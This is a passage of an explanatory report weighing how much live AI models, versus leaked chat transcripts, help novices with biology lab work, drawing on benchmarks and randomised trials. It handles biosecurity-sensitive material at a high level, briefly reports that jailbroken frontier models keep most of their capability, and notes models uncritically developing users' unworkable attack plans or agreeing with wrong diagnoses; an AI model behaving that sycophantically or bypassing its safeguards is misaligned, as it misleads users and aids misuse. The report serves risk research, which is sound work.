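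The strength of the objection depends on how many failures a project involves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people using written sources get past 80% of failures and that a live model raises this to 90%. The model makes a modest difference to someone who meets one failure. Someone who meets eight has a 17% chance of getting past all of them with written sources (0.8⁸) and a 43% chance with the model (0.9⁸). This calculation is too pessimistic about written sources, since people sometimes get past a problem they don't understand by starting again with fresh materials. Even so, continued assistance should matter more in long projects with many separate obstacles than in short ones. Refusals should also prevent more in long projects, as long as the person has no other model to ask.

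The objection also lowers the estimated uplift from a leaked transcript, whose readers could have found the same fixes in public guides.

A common failure can also be hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and says that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. A manual may contain the right fix, but readers can't use it if they can't tell which entry describes their problem. A live model might help a beginner match a messy result to a well-known cause, if its diagnoses are good enough.

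### How well models troubleshoot

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its design. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing would succeed on at most about one question in 16. According to SecureBio, the test covers methods that people could misuse but excludes overtly hazardous material.

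For comparison, 36 expert virologists also answered questions from the test and got 22.1% right on average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. The experts' average was low partly because the marking was strict, and in a real laboratory a virologist could have asked a colleague.

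Newer models score higher than every expert who took the test. SecureBio measured 52.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations from April. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own test and 57.8% in SecureBio's, which left out questions the model refused. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear improvement in biology. The best scores on this test have risen little since April, and the models still get more than 40% of the questions wrong under its strict marking.

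OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on three other tests of practical laboratory knowledge as well:

| Test | Number of questions | Expert score used for comparison | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
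| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

For the first three tests, the expert score is roughly the 80th percentile of the experts tested. For the last test, it is the score of the experts' most common answers. In the final column, OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The model scores above the experts on the tacit knowledge test only with this adjustment.

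TroubleshootingBench comes closest to the situation of someone whose experiment has just failed. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and that were not available online. They introduced realistic mistakes, such as poor mixing technique, and described the failed results. The model had to identify and fix each mistake in its own words, and it did better than most of the 12 experts who tried the same questions.

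GPT-6 Astra scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, which puts glaring errors into common published protocols. This is surprising if common failures are the easy ones. But the two tests used different experts and different questions, so comparing them may not reveal much about which failures are hard for models. Models did better against experts on SecureBio's own test of similar work in routine molecular biology. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 60%, again above every expert tested.

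Sivakumar and colleagues at Benchling, a laboratory software company, provide a test independent of the AI developers. They built their questions by comparing 96 published protocols with the versions scientists had adapted from them. Of the nine models tested with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. No scientists took the test, so it is unclear how these scores compare with an expert's. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models, marked the answers. Claude Opus 5 marked a sample of the same answers about six percentage points higher on average.

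The models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental results. They were worse at judging which explanation or approach an expert would consider most likely or best. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest this may explain the models' weaker results in troubleshooting and adaptation. Singhal gives examples of answers that sounded sensible but ignored how experiments work in practice. Some models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and some missed small changes in technique that could ruin an experiment.

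Asking again improves the odds of getting a good answer. Always picking the best of ten answers would have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.2% to 75.3%. An expert might pick good answers fairly often, but a novice might have to try ten plausible diagnoses one by one.

### Where conversation falls short

In all these tests, an expert had already worked out which details to include in the question, whereas a beginner has to do that alone. The two students might report that they followed the protocol and saw no band, without mentioning that they had left the enzyme in a warm room. The model might ask about the enzyme, but some answers are unreliable even when it asks the right question. If it asks whether they mixed the tube thoroughly, students who have never seen a properly mixed tube will probably say yes.

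A photograph can supply details that a beginner wouldn't think to describe. METR discusses a laboratory trial in which 40% of participants never uploaded one, though the author was unsure whether images would have helped. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't get the best help the models could give. Tests with a single question and answer can also underestimate a model. Sivakumar and colleagues did not let the models ask clarifying questions before answering, and they think that doing so might improve the scores.

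Some failures give a novice no reason to ask for help. The students might see a perfect band that comes from another plant they handled that morning. They would then identify the wrong species and consider the exercise a success. A tube with no leaf in it should produce no band, so a band there would have revealed the contamination. A model could recommend this check when reviewing the students' plan, and a transcript could include it, but neither helps if the students don't realise they need a check.

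A model may also agree with a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the students decide that their enzyme is too old and ask which one to buy instead. If the model just recommends one, they may lose a week replacing an enzyme that works. Anthropic observed that Claude Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when users objected, but this helps only when the users are right. A transcript has a small advantage here, since a reader's mistaken theory can't change correct advice already in it.

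When a model starts refusing, the loss is probably greatest for people who know enough to describe a failure accurately and test the model's answer, but not enough to diagnose the failure themselves. They could check whether the old enzyme was to blame by running it alongside a new one on DNA known to copy well. If both produced a band, they would know to look for another cause and could go back to the model with a better question.

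## What trials of AI help in the laboratory found

Beginners who can question a live model while working in a laboratory gain much less than the models' test scores would suggest. In the largest trial, people with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than people with only the internet, though they got further through most of the steps. Trials of written work have found larger gains.

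### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. The team recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

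The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The internet group could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, so its members could not ask anyone a question. They were in much the same position as someone working from written instructions, except that they had the whole public internet, including videos, and no AI transcript.

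The five tasks used harmless materials to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes accurately with a pipette, keep human cells alive through several generations, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. The researchers explained the goal of each task but provided no protocol, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

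Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it.

| Task | Success with internet and AI | Success with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The benefit from AI was clearest in growing cells. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and met the standard, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

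There are two reasons for caution. People who drop out may differ between the groups, so excluding them can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, there would still be almost a one in five chance that at least one met the 5% standard.

More than half of the internet group kept their cells alive without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be harder, because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that novices can learn a good deal of practical technique within weeks. Joining DNA and producing the virus proved harder, and more than four in five people in both groups failed each task.

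#### Combining the tasks

So few people completed the harder tasks that little can be learned from comparing the totals. After seeing the results, the researchers therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for each participant's skill and each task's difficulty, and it uses the results on every task to improve the estimate for each one.

Their best estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have done anything from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it, but a larger gain is unlikely. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If the baseline success rate is 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 means about two more successes for every hundred people.

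The AI group's advantage was more consistent in the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the final one in joining DNA, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16. Because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, the step results are not independent evidence. Based on how far each person got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

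AI seems to have been particularly useful in the early steps, such as finding a suitable method and working out which materials it needed. Many people in both groups never got beyond these steps. A good document can supply this kind of knowledge, so a transcript might provide some of the same benefit. With more time, the AI group might have completed the tasks, or they might still have got stuck at the last steps.

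#### A small trial and some wrong forecasts

When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. Four people in the AI group finished, compared with about 21 if the companion study's forecast had been right.

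The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI would change the success rate. They expected AI to multiply it by 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes their figure. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

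The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable many novices to complete this work in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models did not double a novice's small chance of completing it.

Several features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in it, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Other features made the work harder, such as the ban on studying outside the sessions and the fixed end date. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them have both improved since.

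### What the participants got from conversation

Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the models at all. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success at growing cells, the only later task with enough successes to check. Uploading more images did not predict success either. If conversation were the main source of help, heavier users should have done better.

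This is weaker evidence against conversation than it sounds. The best estimate was that heavier use helped, but the uncertainty was so large that it could have hindered people or helped them a lot. Heavier users may also have been the people having the most trouble, since someone whose cells keep dying has more questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how many questions each person could ask.

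Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is a little biased against AI, because participants could divide their praise among several models. But the result fits Collins's point that some knowledge has to be demonstrated, and Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging cells by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Videos cannot answer questions, and neither can transcripts, so YouTube's popularity suggests that a fixed source can be very useful if it shows people what to do, which a text transcript cannot.

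Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them.

The participants' saved conversations suggest that the usefulness of the models depended on the task. People obtained workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For joining DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group did, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, likewise concluded from these records that wrong advice, as well as a lack of hand skills, held novices back.

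The clearest gain came on the task for which the models supplied good instructions, which a transcript can preserve. A leaked transcript would provide much of that gain if the instructions themselves made the difference, but little of it if what mattered was being able to ask the model why the cells looked unhealthy that morning. The AI group's smaller number of attempts fits both explanations, because better instructions prevent failures and better diagnosis helps people recover from them faster.

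### The Los Alamos pilot

Participants in the Los Alamos pilot tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin. Each attempt took three days. ChatGPT gave a large advantage on the first attempt, but the advantage shrinks when the second attempts and the final laboratory test are included.

Romero-Severson and colleagues let people who failed try once more. Their text describes one additional success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives a total of three. Their table of individual results supports the total of three. The table also shows that some people completed every step without making the protein, since the chemical test at the end found no trace of it.

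| Result | Internet alone | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished every step on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished on the first attempt, protein confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Finished every step within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts, protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On every row the ChatGPT group is ahead, but on three of the four rows by only one person.

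The internet group also had help beyond its fixed sources. An expert offered help to volunteers in either group who got stuck, and those who could not continue received brief guidance before their second attempt. The expert may have supplied some of the troubleshooting that the internet group would otherwise have lacked, in which case the pilot understates the value of a live model. The Active Site trial avoided this problem by giving participants no technical help.

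Some volunteers said ChatGPT's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed their work. This would be a bigger problem with a transcript, because its reader can't ask for a shorter version.

### Much larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they only had to answer questions or design something on a computer. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific and programming experience, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

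*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' average.

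The study contains some evidence that continued conversation helped. On most tasks, people with AI improved their answers as they worked, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. The researchers used a language model to analyse what participants wrote, and found many more corrections of major errors when participants had AI. They suggest that error correction may account for more of the gain than explanations or information, even though only 12% of participants considered it the most useful kind of help.

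Other results suggest that novices could have done as well or better with a single good answer. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% with a single attempt at each question, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. A saved copy of a model's answer would therefore have been more useful than the average novice's conversation, if somebody had already asked the same question. That is plausible for a test question, but less so for a question about a failed experiment in one person's laboratory.

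On a very difficult general exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps with open-ended problems. But a few participants found questions from this exam online, so the result is less convincing than the others.

#### When everyone had the right paper

The main exception was a long virology design task, in which the average score was 0.582 out of 1 without AI and 0.534 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before they began, all participants had received the published paper the task was based on. The researchers suspect this reduced the advantage of AI, because participants had to understand the method but didn't have to find it.

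If so, one well-chosen document can replace much of the help that AI gives with work on paper. This is the study's closest test of a leaked transcript, and it counts against the reassuring view. If a transcript contained the right method, a live model might have little to add until the practical work began.

The explanation is a guess, since no group attempted the task without the paper. The models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, and the models refused some requests. Even if the explanation is right, a paper by scientists who have made a method work is probably a better guide than a chatbot's account of it. Nobody had to carry out the design, so nobody needed help with a failed experiment.

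### Trials with newer models

#### Protocols written by biologists

Anthropic repeated this kind of test with biologists in a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in April 2026. The biologists had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and did no laboratory work. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

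| Who wrote the protocol | Number of attempts | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two critical failures. Anthropic adds that there would be a considerable gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

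Biologists working with the model did no better than the model alone. This suggests that 16 hours of conversation added little to the document the model could write by itself, which anyone could save and circulate. The trial ended before the experiment would have started, so it did not test whether conversation helps a reader carry it out. The groups were also small, and the model had more tools when it worked alone.

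The company also asked ten biologists with similar training to use the same model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. In several cases the model developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. A person who shares only the final plan from such a conversation would pass the mistake on.

Anthropic later judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Unlike the novices in the Active Site trial, such attackers may already have the laboratories and trained staff to carry out a better plan.

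#### Trials by the British government

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. The institute scored protocols with a marking guide and checked the guide by trying out selected protocols in a laboratory.

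Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* said this made success almost five times as likely, but a ratio of odds can exaggerate the change in probability. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is only 2.7 times as high.

According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This finding is more relevant to practical work, but it doesn't show how many would have succeeded without the model. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people with only the internet grew cells. In its December report, AISI said it aimed to release more of its results on how people use models in the laboratory.

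#### How quickly the results go out of date

The evidence from practical trials is older than that from tests of the models themselves. Active Site's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's November 2026 test of routine laboratory work is much more recent, but it included no novices.

Someone who helped run the Active Site trial argues in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that such trials should ideally take place every six months. The essay says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise them, more than a shortage of money. It also calls for researchers to begin piloting trials with experts, and cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study.

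In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot outside biology, researchers randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If newer models bring similar improvements in the laboratory, the gap between a live model and an old transcript will grow, because the transcript doesn't improve.

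### The missing transcript group

None of these trials included a group that had the internet and a saved transcript but no live model. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) extends this research to another field, but it also examines the effect of access to AI, not of saved answers.

In a three-group trial, researchers would randomly assign novices to attempt the same harmless laboratory task with the internet alone, with the internet and a transcript, or with the internet, the same transcript and a live model. The third group also needs the transcript, so that it differs from the second only in being able to ask new questions.

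The choice of transcript could decide the outcome. A conversation in which an expert asked well-chosen questions would probably be more useful than one in which a novice followed a wrong diagnosis for a week. Researchers could give each reader a different transcript, drawn at random from a large collection, so that the result does not depend on one unusually good or bad example. Active Site recorded its participants' conversations, so a suitable collection already exists for its tasks, although the models that produced it are now old. The readers should work in a different laboratory from the original users, because a leaked transcript usually would not fit its reader's equipment.

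The task must also be difficult enough for people to get stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest giving participants incomplete materials or mislabelled samples, to create problems that are hard to diagnose without AI. This would test troubleshooting well, but it would favour the live model if such faults were more common in the trial than in ordinary work. Researchers could give planted faults to half the participants and normal materials to the rest, to see how much the faults affected the result.

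The table shows how to read some possible results. The completion rates are invented.

| Internet alone | With transcript | With transcript and live model | What it would mean for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 50% | The transcript adds little, and later refusals could still prevent most of the gain from AI. |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | The leak has already provided half of the gain, and refusals could prevent the other half. |
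| 30% | 48% | 50% | The leak has provided almost all of the gain, so refusals would do little to stop people who have the transcript. |
| 30% | 31% | 32% | Neither kind of AI help makes much difference to these novices. |
| 30% | 22% | 50% | The transcript misleads its readers, and a live model corrects or outweighs its errors. |

Such a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would take more than 1,000 people, roughly seven times as many as Active Site recruited. Detecting a difference between 30% and 50% would take only about 90 people per group. A small trial could easily fail to detect an important difference between the transcript and the live model, and a company or its critics could then mistake the lack of a significant result for proof that the two were equally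 useful.

Measuring how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, would give more information from fewer people and show where the groups separate. If transcript readers keep up with the live-model group while choosing a method and materials but fall behind after their first failed experiment, the live model is mainly helping with troubleshooting. If they fall behind from the start, the saved instructions are probably wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

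## How often AI-written instructions are wrong or incomplete

AI-written laboratory instructions still tend to contain serious mistakes, and a single one can make a whole procedure fail. Accuracy also determines how much more useful a live model is than a leaked transcript. If the instructions are mostly right, the transcript preserves most of the help the model could give, because few mistakes are left to correct.

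Nobody appears to have measured accuracy across a representative sample of leaked transcripts. The evidence comes from protocols that graders checked for errors, a detailed review of novices' actions in one trial, and conversations that someone had picked out as alarming.

### False, missing and unsuitable steps

Instructions can go wrong because a step is wrong and would fail for anyone, because a step is missing, or because a step that works in the author's setting doesn't suit the reader's equipment, materials or surroundings.

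A cake recipe could have all three problems. It might list a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon, leave out the step of cooling the melted butter before adding the eggs, and give an amount of baking powder that works at sea level but makes the cake collapse at high altitude.

| Mistake | Who can notice it by reading | What might reveal it during the work |
|---|---|---|
| False step | An expert, or a novice who compares several sources | A failure, though often not an obvious cause |
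| Missing step | Someone who has done the work, or a novice with a fuller version to compare | A failure, or a point where the reader does not know how to continue |
| Unsuitable step | Someone who knows both what the step assumes and what the reader's conditions are | A failure that the author never had |

A novice can catch the salt error by checking three other recipes, since none of them will ask for a tablespoon. The missing step is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Even an expert who always lets the butter cool may fill in that step without thinking and judge the recipe complete, although a beginner who followed it exactly would scramble the eggs.

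An expert who reads the recipe in London will also approve the baking powder, because the amount is right for London, unless the expert knows that the reader lives in the mountains. Similarly, experts who review a leaked transcript can find its false steps and some of its missing ones, but they can't say how well it fits a stranger's laboratory. They probably overestimate how far a novice would get with it.

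Novices have more trouble with all three. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason the models' high test scores did not lead to success in the Active Site trial. Unlike experts, novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next.

Some mistakes cause no visible failure, so a novice doesn't get the warning that a failed experiment would give. *What does the model see?* (Ali, 2025) gives a harmless example from plant genetics. A researcher asks ChatGPT for a program that adds scores to a list of genetic variants, and the program matches scores to variants by their position on the chromosome. Different variants can occur at the same position, so the program may give one variant another's score. The program runs on the first attempt, the graph looks convincing, and the later calculations are done correctly, but on a table with wrong scores. The user can find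 the error only by checking that the matched entries are the same variant, and nothing prompts them to ask a model about it.

### Wrong materials in the Active Site trial

Many failures in the Active Site trial that looked like poor laboratory technique began with a wrong choice at the computer. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the DNA-joining task, which 16% of the AI group completed. Participants could choose their materials for this task entirely on a computer, before doing any practical work.

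Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct and 4 as wrong. Only 12 people succeeded, so a lack of hand skills seemed to have stopped the other 44 who had chosen correctly.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had used in their final attempt.

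| What happened in the final attempt | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method, and failed | 17 |
| Used the right materials and method, and succeeded | 12 |

The 27 include the 4 people the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Of the 29 people whose attempts could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Under the original count, the success rate was 12 of 56, or 21%. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that ruled out success regardless of their technique.

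If those 31 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 of them would have finished the task, roughly doubling the total. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%.

The notebooks record what participants used, which is not always what a model told them to use. Participants might have ignored or misread good advice, so the figures don't measure the models' error rate, although the team read the saved conversations and found that wrong advice was frequent. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether people with the internet alone chose any better.

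A list of the right materials is explicit knowledge, so a leaked transcript that contained the correct answer could have saved many of these people from failure. But the correct answer depended on which materials this particular laboratory offered. A reader choosing from a different list would need a different answer, which the transcript could not provide.

The results also suggest that a live model is less good at correcting errors than one might hope. All 31 people could question several models throughout the eight weeks, yet their final attempts still used the wrong materials or method. When an experiment fails at the end, it may not be clear that the mistake was a choice made at the start, so a novice may spend the remaining time practising a technique that was never the problem.

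Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly worded questions much less well. In a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, they add that participants got less help than a leading model could now give in text. Better first answers make both transcripts and live conversations more useful. Better handling of vague questions mainly helps people who can still ask a model questions, and novices ask many vague ones.

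### Error rates in newer models

Anthropic's trial of protocol writing provides the most direct count of serious errors. Biologists in the trial averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18 with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 2*, the average with the still older Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.6. The groups were so small that the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be due to chance.

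Instructions can be mostly correct and still be far from working. The protocols averaged 4.3 failures on 18 critical points, so they got about 76% of the points right. If the errors were independent, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would have all 18 points right (0.76¹⁸ is about 0.7%), and nobody in the trial produced one. On the same assumption, a writer would need to get each point right about 96% of the time to have an even chance of producing a protocol with no critical failures.

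The pattern is similar for ordinary scientific questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) described a small comparison in which several AI models wrote reports on a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, wrote the question and gave the reports marks of about 75% to 85%. Claude Opus 5 got 75%. Quick rated its factual accuracy as high but thought it should have noticed that one of its sources was inconsistent. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got 85% at its highest effort setting and 75% at a lower one.

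This was one question with one marker, and it asked for an explanation of a method rather than a procedure to follow. Quick's criticism is still useful because it describes a mistake that checking individual facts would miss. A model can report each source accurately but leave a contradiction between them unresolved. An expert would see the contradiction and decide which source to believe, but a novice might follow one source in one step and the other in the next.

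Error rates go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened significantly. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same requests to recent models, the models rarely invented references.

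Invented facts in specialised subjects had also become less common but had not disappeared. This result is more relevant to unusual laboratory procedures, because a model may have read only a few papers about them. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the progress extends to hard problems. It found that many test questions are no longer informative about what models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

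A transcript copied from a chatbot in 2025 still contains the errors the model made then. An accuracy estimate from 2025 may therefore be a good guide to transcripts from that year, even if it is a poor guide to current models. Transcripts leaked from recent models are likely to be more accurate, and therefore more worrying.

Bypassing a model's safeguards used to make its answers much less accurate, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss was much smaller for the strongest model it tested. On scientific tests, a weaker Claude model lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the strongest lost only 7.7%.

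### What experts thought of real conversations

The best-known examples of hazardous answers from real chatbots are in conversations that scientists shared with The New York Times. In one, a scientist in the American Midwest, who requested anonymity, asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes long reports, for a step-by-step protocol for making a dangerous virus. The answer ran to 8,000 words. He told the newspaper that it was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

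Both parts of that judgement can be true. A skilled reader might correct the errors in an afternoon and save weeks of collecting papers. Whether the text helps a novice depends on where the errors are. A wrong date in the introduction is harmless, but one wrong step could ruin everything after it. The newspaper had good reason not to say how many errors there were or what kind, since a list would help people fix the instructions. Without one, outsiders can't tell how close the text was to working.

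Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google's spokesperson said its biologists had reviewed chats with an earlier Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. The spokesperson added that the newest Gemini models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. OpenAI said one of its examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm.

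These replies concern the text's usefulness more than its accuracy. Saying that it lacks detail means that steps are missing. Saying that its contents are already public is a claim about what people could find without the AI, and gives no reason to think the text is wrong. If anything, a faithful summary of published papers is more likely to be right than something the model made up. The companies and the scientist could therefore agree on how accurate the 8,000 words were and still disagree about whether they were dangerous.

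The replies also concerned particular conversations with the models of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background. That doesn't contradict what Sanderford said in April about older transcripts, but it would be a mistake to apply it to transcripts from newer models.

The New York Times also showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the ideas for spreading an infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus this way and compared the job to taking apart a Swiss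 watch and putting it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI.

Their comments are mostly about who could use the advice. Hanke's remark was about the ideas, and a realistic idea can still come with instructions that don't work. Other experts have been less impressed by the ideas too. OpenAI asked two pandemic specialists to question GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, using short, open-ended requests like those of someone with little knowledge. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model struggled to combine known facts into new threats. The difference may have as much to do with the questions as with the models, since several of the scientists who supplied the newspaper's transcripts had spent years thinking about what to ask.

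#### The Wall Street Journal's report

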